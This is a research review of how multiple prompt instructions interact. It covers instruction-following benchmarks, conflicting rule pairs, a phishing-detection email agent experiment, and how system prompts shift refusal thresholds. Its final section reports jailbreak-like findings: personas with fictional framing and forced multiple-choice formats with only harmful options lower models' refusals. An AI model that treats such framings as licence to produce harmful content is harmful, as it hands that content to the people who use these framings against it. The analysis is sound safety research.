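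Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, measured the joint rate for lists of 10 to 160 rules, such as word counts, forbidden words and exact opening lines. By 80 rules, every answer from all five models tested, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, broke at least one rule. This held regardless of the list's format and whether it was in the system prompt or the user's message.

Such a result can occur without interference. A model that follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time, with independent failures, will follow all of them in fewer than 2% of answers. Eliav collected 160 answers per model at that length, so this model would be expected to produce only two or three perfect ones. Once the joint rate is zero, it also can't fall further, so it can't show whether more rules do any harm. At 160 rules, Eliav did find that moving the rules between the system prompt and the user's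 message helped two models, hurt two and had no effect on the fifth.

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) measured the average rate instead. Their benchmark, IFScale, asks for a business report that contains up to 500 specified keywords, each of which counts as one instruction. When given 500 keywords, the best of 20 models included 68% of them, or about 340. At that rate, the chance of including all 500 is effectively zero.

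*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarizes three ways in which models declined as the number of keywords grew. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number of keywords and then deteriorated quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined roughly linearly, and GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined exponentially. With 150 to 200 keywords, models missed later keywords noticeably more often than earlier ones, but this difference disappeared in the longest lists. None of these curves is flat, so whether a model included a keyword depended on its context. The cause might be the number of instructions or the length of report needed to fit them.

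These models are from 2025 or earlier, and the limits have since risen. In *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, the software company Arize repeats the test on 2026 models and claims a roughly tenfold improvement.

In most of these experiments, adding instructions also changes the mixture of instructions and the difficulty of the task. Kutomanov tried to avoid this by using only one kind of rule. The model receives a meaningless text and a list of rules, each replacing one word with another. The rules can't conflict, and a program can check each one wherever it applies. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could follow about 37 or 38 rules and still make 95% of replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, the number dropped to 18 or 19. Text length and the position of a word also affected the results, so the statistical model that produced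 these figures includes them.

| Study | Instructions per prompt | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasileva | 1 to 12 | Average rate and joint rate | Average falls from 72% to 29%, joint from 71% to 1.4% |
| Eliav | 10 to 160 | Joint rate | Zero by 80 rules |
| Jaroslawicz and colleagues | 10 to 500 | Share of keywords included | 68% at 500 for the best model |
| Kutomanov | Varied to find the 95% limit | Share of words replaced correctly | 95% at about 37 or 38 rules |

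Kutomanov's result is the best evidence here that the number of rules itself lowers compliance, because compliance fell even though no two rules conflicted. However, it comes from one small model and an artificial task. Even if the effect is general, specific rules may also conflict in ordinary prompts, where rules about length, format and wording all apply to the same text.

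## All pairs of twenty-two instructions: which ones conflict

Vasileva removed every combination of constraints that no answer could satisfy. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, kept such combinations because nobody screens real prompts for them. They also tested every pair of instructions, so their results show which pairs conflict.

Anand and Chattaraj's benchmark has 22 instructions that a program can check. Some concern format or length, such as valid JSON (a strict data format for software), exactly five bullet points, or at most 50 words. Others require all lowercase, a last line starting with "Summary:", or two named sources. Three mid-range models answered requests for advice with 1 to 20 of these instructions attached. For each number of instructions, Anand and Chattaraj drew 30 random sets and paired each set with ten requests.

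The table shows the average share of instructions that each model followed. The two middle columns are calculated from the benchmark's design, using its list of incompatible pairs.

| Instructions | Stacks with the JSON rule | Stacks with an impossible pair | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 96.4% | 95.9% | 96.4% |
| 5 | 23% | 39% | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.5% |
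| 16 | 73% | 99.5% | 62.1% | 53.5% | 25.9% |
| 20 | 91% | 100% | 60.4% | 43.3% | 20.0% |

These are average rates for individual instructions, so the product rule can't explain the decline. GPT-5-mini was slightly ahead of the others at five instructions and far behind at sixteen. On programming tasks with twenty instructions, it followed 44% of them, about the same as Sonnet, so its weakness depends on the task.

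### How the pair measure works

For each of the 231 pairs, Anand and Chattaraj gave the models both instructions and calculated

interaction = rate of following both − (isolated rate of A × isolated rate of B).

An interaction of zero means the product rule holds, a negative value is a conflict, and a positive value is a synergy. When the instructions were given separately, Sonnet always followed "exactly five bullet points" and the instruction to include an "Assumptions" section with at least two items. When they were given together, it never followed both, so the interaction is 0 − 1 × 1 = −1, the lowest possible value.

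Here are six of the ten strongest conflicts for Sonnet among pairs that Anand and Chattaraj consider possible to satisfy:

| Pair of instructions | Isolated rates | Product | Both followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON; title of at most ten words | 100%, 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Exactly five bullets; "Assumptions" section | 100%, 100% | 100% | 0% |
| "Summary:" as last line; "Confidence:" line | 100%, 95% | 95% | 0% |
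| Valid JSON; three numbered citations | 100%, 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Three numbered citations; two named sources | 90%, 85% | 77% | 5% |
| At most 50 words; "Reasoning" section | 100%, 100% | 100% | 40% |

These joint rates are too low to be explained only by failures that fall in different answers, which can lower a joint rate even when neither separate rate changes. If Sonnet still used numbered citations in 90% of answers and named sources in 85%, it would do both in at least 75%, but it did both in 5%. The same calculation shows that at least one of the two separate rates fell in each of the ten strongest conflicts.

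Some of these conflicts may arise because the model and the checking program apply an instruction differently. For example, a natural answer might give five bullets of advice and then list its assumptions in two more. If the program counts all seven, the answer fails, although a person might accept it. The published rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about twenty answers per pair. That sample is large enough to detect a fall from 100% to 40%, but not a small interaction.

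### One answer in JSON and four failures

Anand and Chattaraj illustrate the problem with a prompt containing eight instructions, of which GPT-5-mini followed four. Its answer was valid JSON, mentioned a year, used the word "therefore", and had 29 words, within the limit of 50. It lacked the "Summary:" line, the short title and the "Assumptions" heading, and it contained a capital letter although the prompt required lowercase.

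They attribute all four failures to the choice of JSON. This is right for the summary line and the heading, because a JSON object has no place for a free-standing line or a heading. They also claim that JSON labels force a capital letter, but the labels can be lowercase, and their own list of impossible pairs doesn't include JSON with lowercase. It does include lowercase with "Summary:", which needs a capital S.

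The title is harder to judge. GPT-5-mini wrote its JSON on one line, so the first line had 29 words. If the JSON were spread over several lines, the first line would contain only a brace. Sonnet never followed both instructions in this pair, which suggests that the program may not accept a brace as a title.

No answer could have followed more than six of the eight instructions. An answer without JSON could have followed six of the other seven, because two of those exclude each other. An answer in JSON could have followed five or six, depending on the title. GPT-5-mini chose JSON and followed four, so it could have followed at least one more in that format.

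### Impossible pairs and behavioral conflicts

Anand and Chattaraj list 15 pairs as logically impossible. Nine include the instruction to answer in JSON, which rules out bullet points, required headings and fixed opening or closing lines. Three combine the lowercase rule with a phrase that starts with a capital. Two combine a fixed line with the rule to put the whole answer in a code block. The last pair combines a maximum of 50 words with a minimum of 150.

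In the other 216 pairs, a model could follow both instructions, at least in principle. A significant conflict in one of these pairs is a behavioral conflict, meaning that the model often doesn't follow both. Sonnet had 26 behavioral conflicts (12% of the 216 pairs), Gemini had 34 (16%) and GPT-5-mini had 23 (11%).

Anand and Chattaraj give the share as about 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%. The estimate lies outside the interval, so at least one of the numbers is wrong or they come from different calculations. That interval would fit an estimate of about 8%, or 17 or 18 pairs. For 26 pairs, the usual formula gives roughly 8% to 16%. Anand and Chattaraj warn that the count depends on the rule for significance. They predicted before the experiment that at least 15% of pairs would conflict, and Sonnet's share reaches that level (17.7%) only if the impossible pairs are included.

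All three models had more synergies than behavioral conflicts, with 42 synergies for Sonnet, 48 for Gemini and 27 for GPT-5-mini. The instruction to name two sources featured most prominently in these synergies. Anand and Chattaraj suggest that requiring a section gives the model somewhere to put the sources. Part of the effect may also come from the checking program, which missed the sources in three of fifteen answers that a person had accepted and might detect them more easily in a separate section.

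Synergies can also appear when neither instruction affects the other, because some requests are harder than others. On *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark with one to three constraints per task, all 14 models scored higher than the product rule predicts, by an average of 3.0 percentage points with two constraints and 6.0 with three. The paper attributes this to shared task difficulty.

### Whether the models share the same conflicts

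Anand and Chattaraj describe the pattern of conflicts as reproducible across models. As evidence, they give the rank correlation between two models' interactions over all 231 pairs, which is 0.27, 0.28 or 0.23, depending on which models are compared. A correlation of 1 would mean that both models rank the pairs in the same order, and 0 would mean that the orders are unrelated.

The impossible pairs account for much of even this weak agreement. No model can satisfy them, so they should be near the bottom of every ranking. If all 15 were at the bottom for two models and the other 216 were in unrelated orders, the correlation would be about 0.18. The reported values would then require a correlation of only about 0.06 to 0.12 among the other pairs. So a list of behavioral conflicts measured on one model is a poor guide to the conflicts in another. Agreement between the advice task and a mathematics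 task was higher, at 0.44, though the impossible pairs raise that figure too.

Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, also found differences between models. They gave seven models up to 20 of 21 constraints for tasks such as marketing emails and product reviews, and calculated the correlation in compliance between each pair of constraints. The correlation between answering in JSON and starting with a special marker was −0.53 for Qwen3 8B and +0.63 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A target for reading ease and a list of required keywords were negatively correlated in four models, at −0.28 to −0.34, perhaps because the keywords made the text harder to read. Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no correlation that strong for this pair.

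But these correlations give little information about how often an instruction fails. In the same study, Qwen3 and Claude used the marker in 100% of answers and JSON in more than 99%. Pass/fail results can't be correlated without some failures, so Purpura and colleagues must have used a finer measure, probably the partial scores that their checking programs assign.

### How much of the collapse the pairs explain

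Every stack of 20 instructions contains at least one pair that can't both be followed. An answer can follow at most 18 of the 22 instructions, for example by ignoring the instructions for JSON, lowercase, the code block and one of the two length limits. For random stacks of 20, the best possible answer follows about 82% of the instructions on average.

A model can get that far only by ignoring the JSON rule. If it obeys the rule, it has to break almost all the instructions that JSON excludes, and the ceiling drops to about 55%. Across all stacks of 20, including the few without JSON, a model that always obeyed the rule could average no more than about 58%. Sonnet averaged 60%, so it probably ignored the rule in some stacks. Anand and Chattaraj found that the JSON rule was one of the four instructions whose follow rates fell fastest.

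Impossible pairs could account for between 14 and about 38 points of the decline, depending on whether the model obeys the JSON rule. Neither figure explains GPT-5-mini's 20%.

A second experiment shows that some of GPT-5-mini's failures were avoidable. Anand and Chattaraj had Sonnet rewrite each stack as a checklist, grouped by type, with a note on which instruction takes priority in a conflict. The rewriting was not supposed to remove any instructions, so the ceiling should have stayed the same. GPT-5-mini's rate at twenty instructions rose from 20% to 32%. With extra words added to the prompt, or with the instructions only reordered, the rate was 21%.

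Anand and Chattaraj conclude that conflicts between pairs of instructions drive the interference that causes the collapse. But they never use the pair results to predict how often a model will follow a longer stack, and the curves they fit depend only on the number of instructions. GPT-5-mini also fits their conclusion poorly, because it had the fewest conflicts and the steepest decline. They attribute its collapse to accumulation instead.

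Elder and colleagues ran the closest test of this kind, using a conflict score based on prompts with two instructions at a time. After the model had revised its answers, the correlation between the score and the follow rate was −0.79 for lists of two instructions and −0.37 for lists of ten. The correlation for lists of two should be strong anyway, since the score and the follow rate concern the same two instructions.

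Elder and colleagues offer two explanations for the weaker correlation. Models may struggle with more instructions in general, or some conflicts may arise only when three instructions are combined. For example, ten sentences of at least fifteen words each can't fit into a hundred words, although any two of those three limits are compatible. The 50-word limit in Anand and Chattaraj's benchmark could cause similar conflicts, because each required section uses some of the words.

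### Why near-independent failures don't contradict these conflicts

Vasileva concluded that interference between paired instructions is negligible, while Anand and Chattaraj found pairs that a model could never follow together. Both sets of measurements can be right because her φ correlation uses only prompts that contain both instructions, while the interaction measure also uses prompts that contain only one.

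If Sonnet, when given both instructions, always kept the "Assumptions" section and always broke the five-bullet rule, φ would not detect the conflict, but the interaction would still be −1. Vasileva's impossible prompts suggest that models often give up the same instruction each time. When a ban on digits clashed with a requirement for numbers adding up to a given total, models obeyed the ban 91% of the time and never met the other requirement.

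About 70% of Anand and Chattaraj's possible stacks of eight instructions contain two that can't both be followed, and a filter like Vasileva's would have removed those stacks. Deleting one instruction, such as the JSON rule, can make nine others possible to follow again, so her advice that choosing constraints more carefully won't help doesn't apply to these stacks.

### Constraints that the model had already met

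Removing contradictions doesn't guarantee that added instructions are harmless. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested constraints designed to be compatible with the task. For each problem a model had solved, they extracted five constraints from its correct answer, covering method, length, style, keywords and structure. In a check of 200 constraints, 97.5% matched the original answer. They then added the five constraints to the problem and ran the model again.

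Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of 21 models, still solved 97% of the mathematics problems, 93% of the programming problems and 85% of the questions that require combining several facts. GLM-Z1-32B solved only 38% of the programming problems it had solved before.

Some of this loss comes from rewording the problems, not from the constraints. Qi and colleagues selected problems that the model had solved once, and any change in wording can make the model fail a borderline problem. When they lengthened mathematics problems without adding constraints, six models lost 2 to 7 points. That is about half of what the same models lost with the constraints, so Qi and colleagues understate the effect of rewording when they call it negligible.

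They also tested each type of constraint alone on the 15 smaller models, so the results can be compared with the product rule. The prediction below assumes that each constraint leaves the same share of problems solved in combination as alone.

| Task | Still solved with one constraint | Product of the five rates | Still solved with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 88% to 90% | 57% | 87% |
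| Questions combining several facts | 70% to 77% | 22% | 68% |
| Programming | 70% to 87% | 33% | 64% |

All five constraints together lowered performance far less than the product rule predicts. In mathematics, they lowered it barely more than one constraint did. Log-odds give no prediction here because only solved problems were selected, which sets the baseline at 100%. Allowing for the loss from rewording raises the product rule's prediction for mathematics to about 71%, still well below the measured 87%.

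A likely reason is that some problems are fragile and others robust. One added constraint is enough to make models fail most of the fragile ones, so further constraints cause few new failures. In a separate mathematics test, Qi and colleagues increased the number of required keywords from one to sixteen, and most of the drop in accuracy came with the first five. Models included the keywords more than 94% of the time on average but solved only 84% of the problems, a loss that a test of instruction following alone would miss.

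## Two security instructions that did worse together: an email agent experiment

The same method of counting how often a model does what the operator wants under each combination of prompts works for security instructions. In March 2026, a researcher published such counts for email agents, which are models that handle a user's mail. In the benchmark, a model reads an email containing a link and decides whether the user should click it. It should block phishing emails, which imitate trustworthy senders to steal passwords or money, and let legitimate ones through. The researcher tested 11 models on 1,000 emails of each kind with ten prompt configurations.

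GPT-4o mini let fewer than 1% of phishing emails through under one configuration and 97% under another. But most configurations changed both the system prompt and the user prompt (here, the question that accompanies each email). The author therefore ran a factorial experiment on two Google models, in which each prompt was either neutral or security-minded.

In the benchmark's published prompts, a plain user prompt asks "Should I click?", while a security-minded one tells the model to first evaluate whether the email could be phishing. The security-minded system prompt makes protection from phishing the model's main responsibility and tells it to "err on the side of caution".

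The table shows the share of phishing emails that each model caught.

| Which prompts were security-minded | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.8% | 45.1% |
| Only the user prompt | 67.4% | 71.1% |
| Only the system prompt | 98.5% | 97.8% |
| Both | 85.7% | 93.1% |

The security-minded user prompt raised Gemini 3 Flash's catch rate by 14.6 points under the neutral system prompt but lowered it by 12.8 points under the security-minded system prompt. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, −12.8 − 14.6 = −27.4 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the interaction is −4.7 − 26.0 = −30.7 points.

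If an operator already used the security-minded system prompt, making the question security-minded too would have raised the share of phishing emails that reached Gemini 3 Flash's user from 1.5% to 14.3%.

The average effects hide this. On Gemini 3 Flash, the user prompt had an effect of +14.6 points in one case and −12.8 in the other, which average to +0.9. The benchmark's author compares that average with the system prompt's +32.0 and suggests that the wording of the task matters less than the persona in the system prompt, but the user prompt had a substantial effect in both cases.

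### What addition predicts

If the effects added in percentage points, Gemini 3 Flash would catch 52.8 + 14.6 + 45.7 = 113.1% of phishing emails with both security-minded prompts, which is impossible. The same calculation gives 123.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Much of the interaction, measured in percentage points, was therefore unavoidable. Even if both models had caught every phishing email with the two prompts together, the interaction would have been −13.1 points for Gemini 3 Flash and −23.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This also explains why Gemini 2.5 Flash has the larger interaction even though its catch rate fell less.

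One way to predict the two prompts' combined effect is to add their separate effects on the log-odds, which is the same as multiplying their effects on the odds. Gemini 3 Flash's odds of catching a phishing email are 1.12 to 1 with neither security-minded prompt, 2.07 to 1 with only the user prompt and 65.7 to 1 with only the system prompt. The user prompt therefore multiplies the odds by 1.85, so the predicted odds with both prompts are 65.7 × 1.85, or about 121 to 1, which is a catch rate of 99.2%. The measured rate was 13.5 points lower. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same method predicts 99.3%, about 6 points above the measured rate.

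The user prompt helped with one system prompt and hurt with the other. This crossover interaction would appear on any scale, not just log-odds. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the two declines of 12.8 and 4.7 points each have a standard error of about one point if each rate comes from all 1,000 phishing emails.

It is less clear how far the result extends. The two models belong to the same family, and one researcher ran the experiment. The emails are synthetic. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the two models tested, wrote the phishing emails around real malicious links, so it was judging its own writing. The neutral user prompt is also an instruction, so the experiment replaced one question with another, and the reversal might depend on some difference between them other than their attention to security.

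### Catching more phishing or blocking more of everything

For these four combinations, the author reports only how much phishing was caught, not the share of legitimate emails blocked (the false-positive rate). That rate is essential for interpreting the result, because a model that blocked every email would catch all the phishing and be useless. Elsewhere in the benchmark, the most cautious configuration let through only 7% of phishing but blocked 57% of legitimate emails, averaged over the 11 models.

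The fall from 98.5% to 85.7% could thus mean that Gemini 3 Flash became worse at telling phishing from legitimate mail, or only that it became less ready to block. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It assumes that each email gives the model some impression of danger, stronger on average for phishing but with an overlap between the two kinds. The model blocks every email whose impression exceeds a threshold. If H is the share of phishing blocked and F the share of legitimate emails blocked, then

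d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The discriminability d′ measures how far apart the model's impressions of the two kinds are. The criterion c locates the threshold, and a lower c means more blocking.

One other prompt from the benchmark, which paired a security-minded system prompt with a third user prompt, allows a rough estimate of the missing rates. With it, Gemini models caught about 80% of phishing and blocked 9% of legitimate emails, a d′ of 2.2. If Gemini 3 Flash had the same d′ with the other two user prompts, it would have blocked about half of all legitimate emails when given the security-minded system prompt and neutral question, where it caught 98.5% of phishing. With the two security-minded prompts together, it would have blocked about 13%.

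If that is right, many operators would prefer the combination that "did worse". The estimate rests on an untested assumption, but it shows why a lower catch rate alone doesn't establish that the model's judgment got worse.

### System prompts mostly move the threshold

The same theory applies to refusals, with harmful requests in place of phishing and safe requests in place of legitimate emails. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models with 72 system prompts. The prompts came from eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking about unclear ones. Each family had vague versions, explicit versions, and explicit versions that also gave a default action for uncertain cases.

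The prompt family affected the threshold (c) much more than discriminability (d′). Excluding the variation explained by other factors, it accounted for 29% of the variation in c and 8% in d′. All 13 models were more inclined to refuse under the refusal prompts than under the direct-answer prompts. More explicit prompts also lowered the threshold, with average c falling from 0.51 to 0.44 and then to 0.36, but had no significant effect on d′.

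For a model with a d′ of 2.37, about the average in the study, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 81% and refusals of safe requests from 4% to 7%. These values of c are the averages for direct-answer prompts and refusal prompts, respectively.

Some of the differences in d′ may come from how Gupta and Tanwisuth count refusals. They count a clarifying question about a harmful request as a failure to refuse, so prompts that encourage questions can lower d′ even when the model recognizes the danger. The evidence is also thin for the newest models. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 requests, while the ten open-weight models received 850.

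The main limitation for studying interaction is that each prompt had only one safety priority. The statistical model also assumed that the effects of family and explicitness are additive, so its results can't show whether two instructions shift the threshold independently.

### Fixed shifts give non-additive percentages

Suppose a model has a d′ of 2, and each of two security instructions lowers its threshold by one standard deviation, whatever else the prompt contains.

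| Prompt | Phishing blocked | Legitimate emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Neither instruction | 50% | 2% |
| Either instruction alone | 84% | 16% |
| Both instructions | 98% | 50% |
| Addition in points predicts | 118% | 29% |

The interaction is about −20 percentage points for phishing and +20 for legitimate emails. A researcher who measured only phishing would report that the instructions partly cancel each other, and one who measured only legitimate emails would report that they amplify each other. Both results come from the same two threshold shifts, which add. The percentages don't add because a shift changes a rate more when many emails are near the threshold than when few are left to cross it.

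The interaction is smaller on the log-odds scale but doesn't disappear. Adding the effects in log-odds predicts 97% for phishing emails and 60% for legitimate ones. These predictions would be exact if the impressions of danger followed a logistic curve, which has slightly heavier tails than the bell curve. Fixed shifts alone can therefore produce a moderate interaction in log-odds.

However, fixed shifts can't produce the reversal in the phishing experiment, because lowering a threshold never reduces blocking, wherever the threshold was before. For Gemini 3 Flash, fixed shifts would give a catch rate of 99.5% with both security-minded prompts.

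Nor does it help to let each prompt change discriminability by a fixed amount as well. The two formulas together give

z(H) = d′/2 − c,

so if each prompt adds a fixed amount to d′ and to c, it also adds a fixed amount to z(H). A prompt that raises the catch rate in one context must then raise it in every context. At least one of the user prompt's effects, on the threshold or on discriminability, must have depended on the system prompt.

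A specific question about phishing may partly replace the general advice in the system prompt. The security-minded system prompt raised Gemini 3 Flash's z(H) by 2.1 standard deviations with the neutral question, but by only 0.6 with the security-minded question. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the effect fell from 2.1 to 0.9. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and without the missing false-positive rates, we can't tell a change in caution from a change in accuracy.

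### An added permission that changed accuracy too

Another comparison in the phishing benchmark includes both rates. One prompt told models to judge an email mainly by whether the link led to the sender's internet domain. Attackers can defeat this rule by registering a domain and using it for both the sender's address and the link, as in 73 of the phishing emails. A later, longer prompt kept the rule, warned about this trick, and allowed models to block suspicious emails even when the domains matched.

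The table shows the results for two models. The values of d′ and c follow from the formulas above.

| Model and prompt | Matching-domain phishing caught | Legitimate emails blocked | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, rule only | 30.1% | 3.8% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, rule and permission | 76.7% | 8.2% | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, rule only | 63.0% | 2.6% | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, rule and permission | 95.9% | 67.6% | 1.3 | −1.1 |

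The longer prompt made both models block more readily. But GPT-4o mini became better at separating these phishing emails from legitimate ones, while Claude Haiku became worse. With only 73 phishing emails, the catch rates are uncertain by 10 to 12 points, too little to explain either change. Comparing only the models' blocking thresholds would miss this difference.

Other studies also suggest that a fixed threshold shift is an approximation. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that prompts that bias a model's judgments of texts leave d′ only roughly unchanged. In base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, the log-odds shifted by nearly the same amount for every text. After that training, the shift varied considerably from text to text in five of six models, although their log-odds were also more spread out overall.

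A threshold measured on one task may not carry over to another either. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) examined when models decide to act, for example by using a tool. Of the 21 models whose thresholds it could determine well, 18 acted less often than they should have. But a model's threshold on that test was almost uncorrelated with its threshold on three of four other benchmarks. The shifts that Gupta and Tanwisuth measured for refusals are therefore weak evidence about how an email agent's threshold would move.

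### What different prompts change inside a model

Refusal and catch rates measure only a model's output, but Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, examined the computation that produces it. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each transforming the numerical activity it receives from the one before. They compared this activity with and without a system prompt, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when the two patterns have the same structure. They counted a layer as altered if the similarity fell below 0.95.

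They tested 20 system prompts on 17 open models. These are the averages for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters:

| Type of prompt | Example | Layers altered |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | A Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Format | Answer in JSON | 44.5% |
| Subject area | A cardiologist | 26.2% |
| Safety | Never provide harmful information | 7.3% |
| Minimal | A helpful assistant | 4.9% |

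Safety prompts didn't differ significantly from minimal prompts. The gap between personas and safety prompts persisted in larger models. In Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 81.5% of layers for personas and 9.1% for safety prompts. In Qwen2.5-72B, they were 33.0% and 5.1%.

The safety prompts did affect activity inside the 14 smaller models. A simple classifier could use the activity at any layer to identify the type of system prompt at least 85% of the time, compared with 21% by chance. Usama and Chang conclude that models encode safety instructions without acting on them deeply, and that this explains why attackers can so often get around safety rules in system prompts.

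The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because its 100 test questions were general questions about facts, reasoning and creative writing. A rule against harmful information shouldn't change the answers to harmless questions, whereas a Shakespearean persona should change almost every answer. Usama and Chang found that personas altered more layers the further they departed from the model's usual style, from 36% for a kindergarten teacher to 61% for the Shakespearean actor. The figure for safety prompts could be low because they called for little change from the model's usual answers. Measuring their effect on harmful requests would be a fairer test.

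A small internal change can also have a large effect on behavior. Usama and Chang cite earlier evidence that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's internal activity. If so, a safety prompt might move the threshold for refusing without changing most of the model's computation, which would fit Gupta and Tanwisuth's results.

Persona and format prompts change much more of the computation, so they could more easily disturb whatever a safety prompt changes. Usama and Chang tested each prompt separately, so they could not observe whether this happens. Testing it would require measuring the same layers with the safety prompt alone, the persona alone and both together, on requests the model should refuse.

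## Personas and answer formats that lower refusal rates

A persona or an answer format can be harmless by itself and still make a model more willing to answer a harmful request. Two studies from 2026 found that personas and answer formats had large effects, but each compared a single sequence of prompts, from a plain request to one with everything added. Their main results therefore can't show that two changes interact, because that would also require testing each change alone.

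### A persona and a story, changed together

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, had eight models write hate speech to train programs that detect it. The models wrote as a character with a given persona, and the prompts presented the task as fiction. The researchers also measured how often three of the models refused a direct request.

| Model | Refused direct request | Refused with persona and story |
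|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96.2% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 79.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 87.7% |

Which model was most affected depends on the scale. GPT-4o mini had by far the largest drop in percentage points, and its log-odds of refusal fell by 4.1. Gemini and Claude started at 100%, where log-odds are infinite, so their drops can only be bounded. Each rate comes from 3,400 prompts. If 3,400 refusals in a row mean that the true rate was above 99.9%, the log-odds fell by at least 5.5 for Gemini and 4.9 for Claude. But this estimate assumes 3,400 independent tests. A direct request has no persona to vary, so unless the researchers varied the wording, they sent the same 34 requests (one for each target group) a hundred times each.

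The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a harmless persona, because the persona and the story always appeared together. A full factorial experiment would also have tested each one alone. Many of the personas also weren't harmless. Of the 2,285 in the full data set, 1,285 describe people likely to have written hateful posts on the forum 4chan, and the other 1,000 come from a general collection.

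The table may also reflect a third change, in the kind of opinion requested. The refusal rates with a persona match, to the decimal, those of the full data run, in which each model received 155,380 prompts, half of which asked for a positive opinion of the group. If the table uses figures from that run and the direct requests asked only for negative opinions, some of the fall in refusals comes from the milder requests.

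The full run also suggests that a persona or a story can cause refusals. Claude 3 Haiku gave a usable answer to only 12.3% of the prompts. Even if it refused every request for a negative opinion, it must have failed to answer at least three-quarters of the requests for a positive one.

The drop in refusals did not produce a matching amount of hate speech. Zhang and colleagues had six automated judges label the answers, and 3.6% of GPT-4o mini's answers were labeled hateful by at least four of them. Even if all of those answers came from prompts that asked for negative opinions, only about 5% of such prompts produced hate speech. The same calculation gives under 2% for Gemini and about 1% for Claude. Elsewhere the paper gives higher rates for GPT-4o mini, 21.3% with the personas from 4chan and 6.8% with the general ones. Those rates can't describe the same set of answers as the 3.6%, but the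 gap between the 4chan and general personas suggests that the kind of persona matters, not just having one.

Researchers in 2025 also called personas "synergistic" with other ways of lowering refusals. To support that claim, a combination must lower refusals more than a stated prediction that assumes no interaction, not just more than each method does alone.

### Questions in which every option is harmful

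Answer formats can be tested with less ambiguity, because the harmful question can stay the same while the format changes. Chen, Wu and colleagues (*When Choices Become Risks*, 2026) wrote 300 harmful questions in Chinese and English, each with four harmful answer options and no option to decline. They sent the questions to 14 models in seven formats. The simplest was the question alone. Later ones added the options, then an instruction to choose one, then a request to explain the choice, and finally requests for more detail.

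The table shows the share of harmful answers to the English questions for six of the models. For the last column, the researchers added refusing as a fifth option.

| Model | Question alone | Forced choice with explanation | Same, with a refusal option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.7% | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.7% | 66.0% | 1.0% |
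| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.3% | 70.0% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.3% | 96.7% | 6.7% |

For five of the six models, the refusal option removed most or all of the increase. Adding one is an easy fix for an operator whose product makes a model pick from a list. On GPT-4o, the refusal option and a system prompt that put safety first each lowered the rate from 34.3% to 1.3%. Because either fix alone leaves so little to remove, GPT-4o would be a poor model for testing whether the two interact.

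Llama's small change is within sampling error. When given a refusal option, Llama picked it only 2% of the time and refused in its own words another 33% of the time. It had avoided harmful answers about as often without the option, so the lack of a refusal option can't explain why it complied.

The first two columns use different definitions of a harmful answer. An answer to the question alone counted only if it gave harmful help, while an answer in the choice formats counted if it preferred or justified a harmful option. Chen and colleagues therefore added a stricter measure, meant to count only answers with concrete steps or other information that makes the harm easier to carry out. On this measure, the average over all models still rose from 5% to 52% in English. But the researchers also told the automated judge to count a logical reason for choosing the harmful option, which the prompt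 had asked for. GPT-4o's rate on the stricter measure rose from 6% to 32% when they added the request for an explanation, and this rule probably caused part of that rise.

In a further check on four models, Chen and colleagues replaced the harmful options with benign ones but kept the question and the format. The stricter rate, which had been between 27% and 71%, fell to at most 2%, although the models still usually chose an option. So the multiple-choice format wasn't enough without harmful options, and a prompt with four of them contains more harmful material than the question alone.

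### The effect of a format depends on the question and the model

The effect of adding options varied between question sets. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 1% on the researchers' own Chinese questions, but from 5% to 91% on 300 questions and options written by GPT-5. The rates without options were similar, so the scale can't explain the difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that the generated questions may be subtler or closer to the boundary of what a model should refuse. The two sets differ in both questions and options, so the result doesn't show which matters.

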